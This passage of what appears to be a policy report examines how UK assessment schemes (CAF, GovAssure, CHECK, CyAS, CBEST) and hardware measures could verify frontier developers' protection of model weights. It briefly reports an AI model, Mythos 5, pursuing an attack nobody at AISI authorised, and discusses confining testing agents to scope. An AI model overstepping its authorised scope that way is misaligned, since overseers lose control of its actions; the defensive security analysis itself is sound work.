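For everyone else, the framework is only advice. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2025) notes that organisations outside critical infrastructure are encouraged to use it, and the NCSC's list of intended users ends with any others that "may find the CAF a useful tool". A frontier developer would normally belong in this last group, unless one of its services brought it under a regulator or the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill changed its position. Otherwise, the developer can assess itself and keep the grades private, or ignore the framework.

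### An assessment from start to finish

GovAssure, the scheme for checking the government's own critical systems, is an example of the framework in use. The Government Security Group's *GovAssure guidance* (2025) sets out five stages. In the first, the organisation describes its mission and lists its essential services. In the second, it identifies the critical systems behind those services, decides how many to assess that year and gives each one a Baseline or Enhanced profile.

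The third stage is self-assessment, which staff complete in an online tool called WebCAF. According to UK Government Security's *Stage 3*, they must state how they meet each outcome and add a supporting commentary. They do this for each system, and also for the organisation as a whole under the objectives on managing risk and limiting damage.

In the fourth stage, an outside reviewer checks the organisation's answers against the evidence. In the fifth, the reviewer writes a final report with recommendations, and the organisation draws up an improvement plan with help from a government cyber adviser. The report template lists the organisation's own result for each principle beside the reviewer's. The reviewer can raise or lower a grade. In the template's dummy data, for example, a fictional ministry rated itself too high on governance and too low on risk management. An organisation that fails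 one outcome fails the whole principle it belongs to.

For an AI developer, the first two stages might determine the result. If the company listed only its paid chatbot as an essential service, it would assess the servers that run the chatbot. It could leave out the research machines, where engineers copy weights for experiments, and an honest reviewer would approve the company's answers without examining those machines.

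### Who checks the answers

Under GovAssure, lead departments and bodies that run critical national infrastructure must use an independent reviewer, while other government organisations may be reviewed by their peers. The organisation under review hires the independent reviewer from a list of approved firms. The Government Security Group's *GovAssure Reviewers Hub* (2025) announced that from April 2026 only members of the NCSC's Cyber Resilience Audit scheme would be able to carry out independent reviews.

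Under this assured scheme, the NCSC vets private firms that then sell audits. The NCSC's *Cyber Resilience Audit Scheme Standard* (2024) requires the consultant in charge of a firm's audits to be chartered, and the leader of each audit to hold a professional registration one level below chartered. Each firm sends the NCSC an annual report on its work. In October 2024, Catherine H announced in *Cyber Resilience Audit (CRA) scheme launches for assured CAF-based audits* that audits were on sale. The first oversight bodies to adopt the scheme were Northern Ireland's Department of Finance and, in England, the health department with the NHS.

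So even where an audit is compulsory, the NCSC does not have to inspect anyone itself. It writes the framework and vets the firms that audit against it, and those auditors get the benefit of its expertise in how states attack mainly through the framework's text and their training. The scheme's standard does not appear to prevent a frontier developer from buying an audit, but the developer would be the auditor's customer and could presumably decide who read the report.

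Anyone adapting the scheme for AI developers would want to tighten two of its rules. Under GovAssure, a firm that helped to design a system must declare this before reviewing it, but is not automatically disqualified. The audit standard requires auditors to protect customers' information to the standard of Cyber Essentials Plus, which certifies basic defences against common attacks. An auditor's file on a store of model weights would list the store's defences and their gaps, and a state might find it easier to steal the file than to look for the gaps itself. GovAssure addresses this risk by forbidding reviewers to keep the organisation's data on their own networks or devices. It also requires every member of the review team to hold Security Check clearance, a form of government vetting.

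### A hypothetical grading

Suppose a developer keeps its best model's weights in an encrypted store at a rented data centre. The company has agreed that the assessment will cover the store, its network links and any machine that has held a copy of the weights. An assessor grades six outcomes. The tests in this table come from the NCSC's indicators, but the company and the findings are fictional.

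| Outcome | Evidence the assessor asks for | Finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged access (B2.c) | List of administrators, checked against staff records; session logs; records of access reviews | Individual accounts with hardware keys, rights limited by role and yearly reviews, but the rights never expire | Partially achieved |
| Data in transit (B3.b) | Map of all links; encryption settings; an independent test of them | Every link mapped and encrypted; test passed; second route available | Achieved |
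| Stored data (B3.c) | Inventory of copies; a search of servers for very large files; backup records | Store well protected, but a forgotten, unencrypted copy on a test server | Not achieved |
| Supply chain (A4.a) | List of suppliers and subcontractors; contracts; proof of the data centre's security | Good contracts, but the data centre can show protection only against common attacks | Partially achieved |
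| Monitoring (C1.a) | Log samples; list of machines that send logs; a trial search | Full records for the store and the network boundary; gaps in the research cluster | Partially achieved |
| Understanding threats (A2.b) | Threat analysis; examples of decisions that it changed | A state's attack traced step by step, with a defence for each step, but no written method for repeating the analysis | Partially achieved |

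For understanding threats, the company meets seven of the eight indicators for "achieved" and lacks only a document setting out how to do the analysis. Even an assessor who thought the missing document trivial would have trouble awarding the higher grade, because the NCSC's exception is for indicators that do not apply, and this one applies.

The stored data outcome fails because of one file. Both higher grades require every copy of important data to be necessary, and the company didn't know this copy existed. The assessor found it only because someone searched the servers. If the assessor had relied on the company's inventory, the outcome could have passed.

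For supply chain and threat understanding, the main difference between "partially achieved" and "achieved" is that the first concerns common threats and the second concerns "capable and well-resourced threat actors". A profile meant to protect weights from foreign intelligence agencies would therefore have to require "achieved" on both.

The overall result depends on the profile an oversight body sets. The company would meet five of the six outcomes if the profile required at least "partially achieved" on each, but only one if it required "achieved". Neither score measures the chance of a theft, because an intruder who found the forgotten copy would not need to defeat any of the other protections on the list.

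### Keeping a service running and keeping a secret

The NCSC says it designed the framework for vital functions "at risk of disruption as a result of a serious cyber incident". But a thief can copy a model's weights without disrupting the developer's services, and the developer may not notice for months. Most of the framework's indicators refer to the organisation's "essential function(s)", so an assessor has to decide what a developer's essential function is before grading anything.

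If the developer's essential function is serving the model to customers, the principle on data security still covers the weights, because they are data important to that function's operation. The principle covers unauthorised access, alteration and deletion, and extends to information that would help an attacker. But the NCSC defines the harm as an "adverse impact on essential functions", and theft of the weights has no immediate impact of that kind. If the essential function is the safe custody of the weights, any theft is a failure of that function, and the framework's indicators make much more sense.

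Some of the Cyber Assessment Framework's measures suit other kinds of data better than model weights. When an organisation moves important data to a less secure system, the framework recommends supplying limited detail or a read-only copy. A read-only copy works well for data such as the settings of a water company's pumps, because an intruder who can read the copy still can't change the original. But someone who steals a read-only copy of a model's weights has the whole model and doesn't need to change the original.

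Backups present a similar difficulty. The framework requires them, and a developer must hold them centrally or at secondary sites to earn the top grade. The framework also calls for a second transmission route where losing the first would be a serious risk. These measures create more copies and links to guard against theft. They also help against sabotage, because a developer with a clean backup can replace weights that someone has altered. An assessor would have to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of sabotage, and the framework gives little guidance on how to do so.

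The outcomes on response and recovery are less useful against theft. A prompt response might stop a transfer before it finishes, but a recovery plan cannot make a stolen model secret again.

An oversight body could fix much of this without asking the NCSC to rewrite the framework. The NCSC expects some sectors to need their own profiles, interpretations of the indicators or extra outcomes. For AI developers, an oversight body could define custody of the weights as the essential function and set a strict limit on copies. It need not be a regulator, because the audit scheme's definition of an oversight body includes "a government policy organisation". The Cabinet Office could perhaps take the role, although it would have no means of making developers meet the standard.

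### Clusters, researchers and agents

Frontier developers train and run models on accelerator clusters, which are large groups of specialised chips joined by very fast networks. The framework's general requirements for an equipment inventory, secure settings and separation from less trusted networks apply to these clusters as they do to any other computers. Its five outcomes on data security cover understanding the data, moving it, storing it, carrying it on mobile devices and wiping old equipment. None specifically covers data while a chip is processing it, when the model's weights may be unencrypted in the chip's memory. RAND proposes confidential computing to protect data at this stage. The framework's indicators also do not include a physical limit on how fast data can leave storage.

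Insiders are a harder problem, because a developer's researchers need the model for their daily work. The framework limits access to the minimum necessary, but in a research company that could still mean many people. Its strictest access controls apply to privileged users, mainly administrators. A researcher who can load the weights into an experiment might not count as a privileged user, despite being better placed than most administrators to know which files are worth stealing.

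The framework offers some protection against such a person. It calls for the organisation's policies to include checks on staff trustworthiness, and its top grade for monitoring requires the organisation to detect departures from normal behaviour. In research, though, normal behaviour includes moving very large files at odd hours. RAND asks for a dedicated insider-threat programme at SL3, but the framework has no outcome devoted to one.

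The third gap concerns AI agents that carry out tasks inside the developer's network, such as writing and running code. The framework's principle on access control applies to "automated functions" as well as people, so an assessor can ask whether each agent has its own identity and no more rights than it needs. The restrictions on automated decisions also apply to agents. These are sensible precautions against unsanctioned attacks like the one Mythos 5 pursued.

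The other indicator on automated decisions is much harder to satisfy. To score "achieved" for secure configuration (B4.b), an organisation that uses automated decision-making technology must understand well how it works and be able to replicate its decisions. Developers can't fully explain why a large language model takes one action rather than another, and the same instruction often produces different actions on different runs. A strict reading would prevent any company with agents built on these models in the assessed systems from scoring above "partially achieved". An assessor might accept detailed logs and tight restrictions as a substitute, but the framework gives no guidance on how much would be enough.

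### Comparison with RAND's levels

The NCSC does not relate its profiles to RAND's security levels, so any match is an inference. RAND lists specific measures, while the framework describes outcomes and lets an assessor decide whether the organisation's measures are adequate.

The attackers mentioned in the framework suggest a fairly high standard of security. "Capable and well-resourced threat actors" could mean the criminal syndicates of SL3 or the state hacking groups of SL4. A strict assessor could cite that phrase to demand almost anything in RAND's benchmarks, but a lenient one could accept good commercial practice. The NCSC claims only that "achieved" on all 41 outcomes would show security "some way beyond" basic cyber hygiene.

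Meeting the framework's requirements does not guarantee even SL2. SL2 has a servers-only rule and requires outside reviews, whereas the framework permits self-assessment and allows important data on laptops if the organisation keeps the amount small, controls the devices and can wipe them remotely. A developer with perfect grades would probably still meet most of SL2 and a good part of SL3, since it would need separate networks, dedicated machines for administrators, outside testing for vulnerabilities and regular threat hunting. It could still lack the copy-resistant interfaces in SL3 and the hardware limits on output in SL4.

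The government's own practice also suggests that the highest security levels need something other than the Cyber Assessment Framework. GovAssure is for systems classified as OFFICIAL, the lowest of the government's three tiers, and the guidance says it is unsuitable for information at SECRET and above. The main reason may be the rules for handling secret material, which officials could hardly enter in an ordinary online tool, rather than any weakness in the framework. But RAND's SL5 requires protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, and the British government does not use GovAssure to check the systems that hold its own top-secret intelligence.

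## Simulated attacks under NCSC-assured and Bank of England schemes

A simulated attack tests a company's security as an intruder would, so it can find things that an auditor relying on the company's own inventory could miss, such as a forgotten copy of the model weights. The NCSC runs two schemes for such attacks and the Bank of England runs a third. Private firms carry out the attacks in all three. A frontier developer could buy an NCSC-assured test today, but neither NCSC scheme requires it to. If the testers failed to get in, that would be much weaker evidence of security than the company might claim.

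The two main kinds of simulated attack are penetration testing and adversary simulation, also known as red teaming. Penetration testers look for technical weaknesses in a particular system and try to breach it using "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", according to the NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*. In adversary simulation, the testers have a goal, and the exercise measures how well the organisation's controls and staff prevent, notice and stop them. For example, a penetration test of a file store might find 40 flaws, while an adversary simulation might use only one of them but also show that the security team took nine days to notice the intrusion.

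### CHECK and its private testers

CHECK is the NCSC's scheme for penetration tests of public sector systems and critical national infrastructure. Cradduck (2025), in *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025*, says the scheme is compulsory for government systems holding classified data, but any organisation can buy a test to the same standard.

The NCSC vets the firms, which then do the testing. To join, a firm needs at least one qualified team leader and two recent test reports by a proposed leader, according to *The CHECK Scheme and Professional Titles* (2025) by The Cyber Scheme, a body that examines testers. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) also lists checks on the firm's creditworthiness and on convictions for offences such as fraud. The NCSC samples members' work at random during the year.

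Under the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), a team leader must be a permanent employee with a professional title one level below chartered, and the other testers need the title below that. All must hold at least Security Check (SC) clearance. The NCSC does not sponsor every clearance and advises customers to confirm that each one is valid. A customer may require a higher clearance, and a developer aiming for RAND's SL5 probably should.

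CHECK firms must send the NCSC their reports on all systems below SECRET, and their contracts with customers must allow this. For systems at SECRET and above, the customer keeps the report and shows it to the NCSC on request. An AI developer's commercial systems would presumably fall below SECRET, so the NCSC would receive a detailed list of the developer's weaknesses after a CHECK test.

But the NCSC has promised to use these reports only to check the quality of the testers' work and to study trends in anonymised form. It says it will never use them to "name and shame" an organisation. Under those terms, it could learn that a developer had left its weights badly exposed and still have no role in making the company fix the problem. Even so, the NCSC acknowledges that some customers are uneasy about handing over their reports. A developer that shared their unease could buy an ordinary penetration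 test outside the scheme.

The NCSC has not assessed whether CHECK member firms can research specialist technology, such as industrial control equipment, and tells buyers to verify any such claims themselves. Accelerator clusters are probably similar, since a firm that is very good at testing office networks may never have worked on one.

### The Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme

The NCSC launched its Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS) scheme in November 2026, more than a year late. In May 2025, WiredGov's *NCSC announce new measures to boost confidence in cyber resilience* had promised it for "early summer". The scheme is starting as a "Minimum Viable Product", a basic version that lets the NCSC measure demand and improve the method.

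CyAS providers study the customer's technology, its exposure and the threats it faces, then write an attack plan for that customer. The NCSC says providers work towards agreed objectives and are not bound by bought-in threat intelligence or a documented list of attackers' methods. This freedom suits AI developers because few thefts of model weights are publicly known, so past cases would provide little material for a script.

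An exercise typically takes eight to 12 weeks, according to Mondaq's *NCSC Publishes Guidance And Scheme Documents For Cyber Adversary Simulation Scheme*. ITPro's *NCSC issues advice on cyber adversary simulation* describes two starting points. In a "full-spectrum" exercise, the testers start outside the network and have to break in. In an "assumed breach", the customer gives them a foothold inside, and they try to reach something valuable. The NCSC thinks an assumed breach can be better value for organisations whose security is already mature.

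The customers listed in the scheme standard are mostly government bodies, regulators and organisations under some form of cyber oversight. The last category is anyone else who needs a service in line with NCSC advice, which seems broad enough to include a frontier developer.

Providers must use a UK-based testing team and register each engagement with the NCSC in advance, according to ITPro's *NCSC puts critical infrastructure to the test with new assessment scheme*. The NCSC would therefore know about a test of a developer before it started. The customer can pause or stop the test at any time, which is a sensible precaution but also lets a company end a test that is going badly for it. Anyone relying on the result should ask whether the company interrupted the test, and why.

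### CBEST, the Bank of England's scheme

The nearest working precedent for an official test of AI developers is CBEST, which the Bank of England introduced in 2014 for banks, insurers and the firms that run payment and settlement systems. CBEST is threat-led, meaning that testers copy the methods of attackers who might plausibly target the firm being tested and use them on its live systems.

The regulators choose which firms to approach, mainly by how much damage a firm's failure would do to the financial system. Depending on the firm, the regulator may be the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), or the Bank's supervisors of market infrastructure. The Bank's implementation guide divides the exercise into four phases.

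In the initiation phase, the firm and its regulator agree on the scope, based on the services whose loss would matter most, such as payments. The firm sets up a control group of a few senior people who know about the test and can halt it. The security staff who defend the network aren't told, because the test partly assesses them. The firm then hires two kinds of supplier from an approved list, one for intelligence and one for the attack.

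The threat intelligence phase takes about ten weeks. The intelligence supplier works out who might attack the firm and what an outsider could learn about it, and turns this into a few scenarios. The NCSC can comment on the intelligence, so people who see secret reporting can partly correct the private supplier's view of the threat.

Penetration testing takes about 14 weeks, including planning and review. The attack team follows the scenarios towards agreed targets, and the control group keeps the regulator informed. If the team gets stuck early, the control group can help it continue so that the test also covers later defences. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders compare records, and the firm learns which of the attackers' actions its staff noticed.

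In the closure phase, the firm finalises a plan to fix the weaknesses, and its supervisors monitor the work until it is done. The exercise takes most of a year, including initiation and closure.

The Bank and the FCA publish the general findings each year without naming firms. The 2025 edition, like earlier ones, describes mostly ordinary weaknesses: badly configured or unpatched systems, weak passwords, excessive access rights, networks with too little internal separation, gaps in monitoring, and staff whom the testers could trick. These firms are large and closely supervised, and the scheme is more than ten years old, so a young AI company probably wouldn't do much better in its first test.

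Findings about AI developers would be harder to anonymise. A report on a dozen or so financial firms conceals each firm's identity fairly well, but some readers of a report on three frontier developers would correctly guess which was which. The regulator might have to publish less, or delay publication until the companies had fixed the weaknesses.

### Why banks agree

CBEST relies on banks agreeing to simulated attacks, rather than on a law that orders them to. The bank hires and pays the testers. But the same regulator that asks for the test also authorises the bank to do business, and the PRA's rules require firms to deal with their regulators openly and cooperatively.

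If a bank declined a test, the regulators could therefore use their powers under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. They can demand information, commission a report on the firm by an outside expert at the firm's expense, restrict its business, and fine it for breaking their rules. Together these powers make refusal pointless, although none of them lets a supervisor hack into the bank. After a test, supervisors can also use them to require repairs that a private tester could only recommend.

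The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, goes further by requiring the financial firms that authorities select to undergo threat-led tests, normally at least every three years.

The government could reproduce CBEST's phases, control group and approved suppliers for frontier developers within months, but AISI and the NCSC would lack the powers of financial supervisors, such as the power to withdraw a firm's licence. A developer could agree to the test, read the report and decline to fix the most expensive weakness, and the officials who had arranged the test could do little about it. Some other body may hold powers that would help, but no British authority has a relationship with AI developers like the one the PRA has with banks.

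### A simulated attack on an AI developer

Suppose that a developer agrees to a test of how it protects its best model. The procedure could borrow from all three schemes.

The company would first form a control group, perhaps its chief security officer, a lawyer, and an engineer who understands the clusters. The group and the testers would agree on an attacker profile, such as a foreign intelligence service that wants a copy of the weights and already controls one researcher's laptop. The testers would then start from that laptop, as in an assumed breach. A second profile might be a disgruntled employee with legitimate access to some experiments.

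Next they would agree on an objective. The testers shouldn't handle the real weights, because a copy on a tester's machine would itself expose them. The company could instead create a decoy file of the same size and format, fill it with meaningless numbers, and keep it in the same store under the same controls. The testers could prove they had reached the decoy by reading a unique marker inside it. They could then try to move it out of the network, which would test any limit on outgoing data without risking the model. To test its defences against sabotage, the company could plant a harmless file among its training data, outside any real training run, and see whether the testers could alter it unnoticed.

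A decoy in one place can't show whether real copies exist elsewhere. If the testers find a real copy, they should leave it alone and tell the control group immediately. This could be the most valuable finding of the exercise, even though it is unrelated to the agreed objective.

The safety limits would need more thought than in most tests. A large training run can occupy a cluster for months, so the company would probably put live runs out of bounds. When a customer excludes a critical component, CHECK requires testers to assess it by other means, such as checking its software version for known vulnerabilities. CHECK testers must not deliberately cause damage, and they must stay in contact with the customer throughout and remove anything they leave on the system. They may not take sensitive data off the customer's network, except what goes into the report.

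Testing firms must also describe their tools, so that the customer knows the tools are safe and come from trusted sources. It would be hard to give that assurance about an AI agent after Mythos 5 pursued an attack that nobody at AISI had authorised. A firm that used such agents would need technical controls to confine them to the agreed systems, because an instruction to stay in scope might not be enough.

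The final report should say how far the testers got, when the defenders first noticed them and what they did about it. Under CHECK, it would also have to list the systems out of scope and any restrictions the customer imposed. If the customer insisted on a test the firm considered unsuitable, the report must record the firm's advice and the customer's decision. These rules would help an official reader see whether the company had arranged an easy test. After the company's repairs, the testers should try the same route again. Andrew Costis of the security firm AttackIQ made this point to ITPro about CyAS, adding that tests also have to change as the organisation's systems do.

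### Permission under the Computer Misuse Act

The testers need the company's permission because their work would otherwise be a crime. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and does not have the consent of someone who is.

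The NCSC's approval of a testing firm therefore gives the firm no right to attack anyone. A minister's request to test a developer wouldn't give it that right either, because the minister does not control access to the company's computers. Someone with the proper authority at the company has to consent, and the consent covers only what it describes, so the scope document sets the test's legal limits as well as its technical plan. GCHQ can obtain warrants to interfere with equipment, but these are for purposes such as gathering intelligence and would be a strange basis for auditing a company's defences.

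Frontier developers keep many of their computers abroad, but the Computer Misuse Act applies if either the tester or the target computer is in the UK. A tester in Manchester who broke into a server in Oregon without permission would therefore commit an offence in the UK, and probably also one under the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Consent removes most of the legal risk in both countries if it comes from a company with authority over the servers. The directors of a British subsidiary may have no authority over servers that belong to its American parent.

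The CyAS rule that testers must be based in the UK also creates a diplomatic difficulty. A foreign team, working under a scheme run by part of GCHQ, would be trying to reach an American company's most valuable file in the United States. The company might be willing, but after the events of September 2026 it might want to consult Washington first.

A developer that rents computing from a cloud provider can authorise an attack on its own accounts, software and data, but not on the provider's underlying systems, which other customers share. The large providers generally allow customers to test what they rent, subject to published rules, and require separate permission for anything more. A test within these limits would leave out the provider's administrators and management systems, which might be the easier way in for a state. Unless the provider also consented to a test of these, the assessor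 would have to rely on the provider's audit reports, and the assessor's report should say so.

### How little a clean result proves

Even if the testers do everything properly and never reach the decoy, a short calculation shows that this establishes little about the company's defences. The company would still naturally say that they had withstood a simulated state attack.

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt of this kind succeeds. If attempts are independent and equally capable, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. To find the largest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, set this expression equal to 0.05. The solution is the 95% upper bound:

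*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For a single failed attempt, the bound is 95%. Even if such attacks succeeded 95% of the time, one test in 20 would still end in a failed attack. The table shows how slowly the bound falls as failed attempts accumulate, and how long the tests would take if run one after another at eight to 12 weeks each.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the chance that one attempt succeeds | Total time |
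|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 8–12 weeks |
| 3 | 63% | 24–36 weeks |
| 10 | 26% | 80–120 weeks |
| 29 | 10% | About 4.5–7 years |
| 59 | 5% | About 9–14 years |

The true value of *p* could be much lower than the bound. Someone who initially considered every value of *p* equally likely would, after ten failed attacks, put the chance that the next one succeeds at about 8%. But an official deciding whether a hostile state could steal a model should care about how high *p* might be, and ten failed attacks can't rule out a one-in-four chance of success.

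A state can attack repeatedly, so even a small chance of success per attempt adds up. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power could mount that many within a few months, though it would be unlikely to aim them all at one company.

The testers learn more than whether they reached the file. If they got through three layers of defence and the security team caught them at the fourth, the company knows which layers to strengthen. If they never got past the first layer, the test gives no information about the others, which is a good reason to start some tests inside the network. A company can also record how quickly its staff noticed each step, and those times may be a better measure of its security than the final result.

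### Where the independence assumption fails

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true in practice. Two teams from the same firm will share methods and habits. Teams from different firms may have taken the same examinations and follow the same standard. If the company excludes its research cluster from the first test, it will probably exclude it from the next nine too. In the extreme case, where all the teams would succeed or fail together, ten failed attacks provide no more evidence than one, and the bound stays at 95%.

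In a less extreme and more realistic case, there is a one-in-five chance that the company has a weakness that a state would find but that testers of this sort never look for. Clean results from more tests of the same sort would not reduce that chance. Hiring a different kind of team, with a different starting point and scope, would do more good than repeating the same test.

The company also changes between tests. It fixes what the last team found, which makes the next attempt harder, but it also hires people, buys equipment and moves files. A clean result in March is little evidence that a server installed in June is secure. Frontier developers grow and rebuild their systems quickly, so their test results will go out of date sooner than a bank's.

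With AI agents, a tester could afford hundreds of attempts if runs were as cheap as those in AISI's Zero Energy test. But runs of one model are far from independent, and a bound calculated from them applies only to attackers like the ones tested. A tester who had only GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke into the network in that test, could have run it 59 times, calculated a bound of 5% on the chance of a break-in, and been completely wrong about GPT-6 Astra.

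### Private testers and hostile states

The same objection is stronger when the attacker is a state. A CyAS team has about three months at most, while SL5 is meant to resist operations that last years. No commercial exercise comes close to such an operation, and no developer would pay for an exercise on that scale.

States also use methods that private testers can't. An intelligence service can bribe or threaten an employee, or place a recruit in the company and wait two years for him to gain access. A testing firm can't lawfully do most of this, and a decent company wouldn't want it to. States can also use vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about. A private team may find one or two during a test but is unlikely to have a stock of them beforehand. GCHQ holds some undisclosed vulnerabilities but is very unlikely to share them with a contractor.

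Testers can get round part of this difficulty by assuming that the state has already bribed an employee or found an unknown flaw. The company gives them an employee's account or access to a server, and they continue from there. A good commercial team can then test quite well whether the remaining defences hold and whether anyone notices the intrusion. The test can't measure how easily a state would recruit the employee or find the flaw. For that, an assessor needs other evidence, such as how the company vets its staff and how much damage any one of them could do.

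A successful attack, on the other hand, is strong evidence. If a private team reaches the decoy in ten weeks, within its legal limits and without bribing anyone, a capable state could almost certainly reach the real weights. A government would therefore need very few simulated attacks to show that a developer falls short of SL3 or SL4. But it could not use them alone to certify that a developer meets SL4, because RAND's benchmark for that level calls for mock attackers with experience of intelligence agencies, and SC clearance shows only that the government has vetted a tester, not that he has this experience.

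## The government research programme on protecting model weights

Audits and simulated attacks both leave an assessor partly dependent on what a company says about its own machines. Some of the missing evidence could come from the machines. On 29 January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI and the NCSC announced a joint research programme on protecting model weights, including ways to prove that the protection works. This is the closest AISI and the NCSC have publicly come to joint work on developers' own security, but the programme's only public output so far is a request for information.

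### What the government asked for

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists four kinds of attack: theft of models, including their weights; compromise of the sensitive data that AI systems process; attempts to change a system's behaviour or disrupt its service; and damage to systems and security measures by AI agents already working inside them. Unlike RAND's 2024 report, the programme therefore covers sabotage as well as theft.

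The government asked industry and universities two questions. The first was how they assess and reduce the risks to weights, sensitive data and system settings. The second was which technologies could strengthen protection in large computing centres, including how mature each one is, what it costs, whether a company could add it to an existing cluster, and what evidence or testing would build confidence in it. The government also asked who would buy such products.

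Respondents had until 28 February to send up to five pages, plus annexes. The government told them to keep their answers high-level and to leave out classified information and sensitive security details. This was sensible, since someone might obtain the answers under the Freedom of Information Act, but it also meant that developers couldn't describe their actual weaknesses.

The government said it would use the responses to refine its research priorities and shape "near-term technical pilot activity", in which it would evaluate different approaches in a controlled environment. It might also publish a short, unattributed summary. It said that the call was neither a procurement nor a funding competition.

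Five of the eight research areas it listed matter most for preventing theft and proving security. The other three are advanced cryptography, better records of what whole AI systems are doing, and defences against people extracting information about a model from its answers.

### Attestation

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a developer's servers run the software the company has described. The company can produce a configuration document, but the document may be wrong or out of date. With attestation, the assessor can ask the server for signed evidence instead. A typical version works like this:

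1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
2. As the server starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different one.
3. The assessor sends the server a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.
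4. The chip signs the hashes together with the random number.
5. The assessor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved versions.

The same method works for weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and refers to that hash in every later proof. If AISI recorded a model's hash when it tested the model, an assessor could confirm months later, without a copy of the weights, that the company was serving the same ones to customers. If a saboteur had altered the stored file before the server loaded it, the hashes would not match.

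A matching hash shows that the weights are the approved ones, but they could still contain a backdoor that someone planted before approval. A hash taken at startup can't reveal a later change in the server's memory. Training is harder to check because the weights change at every step, so there is no approved version to compare them with. An assessor could check the training code and the copies of the weights that the company saves during training.

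The assessor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the signing key. Extraction is easier for an attacker who physically has the chip. This is one reason for the work, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), on linking attestation to evidence that the machine is a particular registered device in a secured data centre. Attestation also covers only the machines the assessor knows to check, so it would not find a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server.

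### Keys that open only on approved machines

Attestation is more useful when a company links it to the encryption of the weights. The government calls this area "digital rights management", after the technology that stops people copying films. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body, described one version in its response to the call.

The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for holding keys. A server that needs the model first sends its attestation. The key goes to a protected area inside the server only if the hashes match the developer's policy, and the server decrypts the weights there. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use the weights without the key.

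An assessor can test this by trying to load the model on an unapproved machine, and can also read the log of released keys, which should list every machine that has opened the weights through this system. That is much better evidence than an inventory written by staff.

But the log can't show unencrypted copies made before the company installed the system, or what approved software does with the weights after decrypting them. If a researcher's approved program can save them to an ordinary disk, the system won't protect that copy. Researchers change their programs all the time, so the company has to either keep approving new versions or write a loose policy. An attacker who can change that policy can approve his own machine, so the people who administer it are an obvious target.

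### Confidential computing

Once a server has decrypted the weights, someone who controls the server can normally read them from its memory. At a rented data centre, this could include the cloud provider's administrators. The Confidential Computing Consortium calls this the "trust gap" and says that the usual safeguards, such as contracts and the provider's certificates, are "governance assurances not cryptographic guarantees". The consortium exists to promote confidential computing, but it is right that a contract can't show what happened inside a server.

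In confidential computing, the chip isolates the model in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts the data it writes to memory. The server's operating system and administrators can't read that data. To test this, an assessor could give a skilled attacker full administrator rights on the server and ask them to copy its memory, which should yield only encrypted data. This test would cover the cloud provider's own staff, one of the things a simulated attack on a rented cluster leaves out.

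Confidential computing can also protect a developer's weights from its assessor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains how an approved program could let a tester run a model without free access to its weights. It notes that AISI has used confidential computing in a pilot of safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. AISI therefore has some experience with one of the programme's main technologies, but it did not evaluate how Anthropic stores its weights the rest of the time.

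Companies already sell confidential computing for running models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. Training a frontier model is much harder to protect because the work is spread over thousands of chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged the technology better suited to checking a single accelerator than to proving claims about a full training run. Nvidia had promised broader support in a later generation of chips, so this limit may not last.

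Other weaknesses would remain even then. The government wants better resistance to side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secret data from signs such as a chip's timing or power use. The consortium warned that secrets may leak through logs and debugging tools, and that nothing can fully prevent people from copying a model through its public interface. *AI Security Priorities* therefore includes restricted input and output channels in its description of confidential computing for AI, since protecting a program achieves little if it can send files anywhere.

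### Gates between networks

Cross-domain solutions control what passes between a trusted network and a less trusted one. Governments use them to move information in and out of classified systems. The data diode, a simple kind, has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so data can travel only one way. A more flexible kind takes each message apart, checks it against strict rules and builds a clean copy for the other side.

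At an AI developer, the weights would be stored on the trusted network. The gate might let in a customer's question as plain text and let out an answer of limited length, but block everything else. An assessor can test the gate by trying to send a forbidden file through it. The assessor can also trace the cables to check for a way round the gate, which a network diagram can't rule out.

A limit on total output is less effective for a popular service, because the service sends out so much text. To use illustrative figures, a billion answers a day of four kilobytes each would total four terabytes, enough to hold a one-terabyte model four times over. If a thousand separate groups of machines shared the work, each behind its own gate, each gate would need to pass only four gigabytes a day. A thief using one gate would then need 250 days to remove the model, even if they replaced every real answer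 with disguised pieces of it. The developer would have to buy and manage a thousand gates, which may be why the government is interested in "commodity" versions.

Gates also slow researchers down, because taking a chart or a results file out of the trusted network requires either a rule that permits it or a colleague's approval. Many researchers will look for a way to avoid both. The government acknowledged the performance problem but not this one, which may be harder to solve.

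### Watching the links between accelerators

Inside a cluster, accelerators exchange data over dedicated high-speed links. An intruder who controls one machine might use these links to reach other machines or the storage that holds the weights. The security software used on office networks wasn't designed for this traffic.

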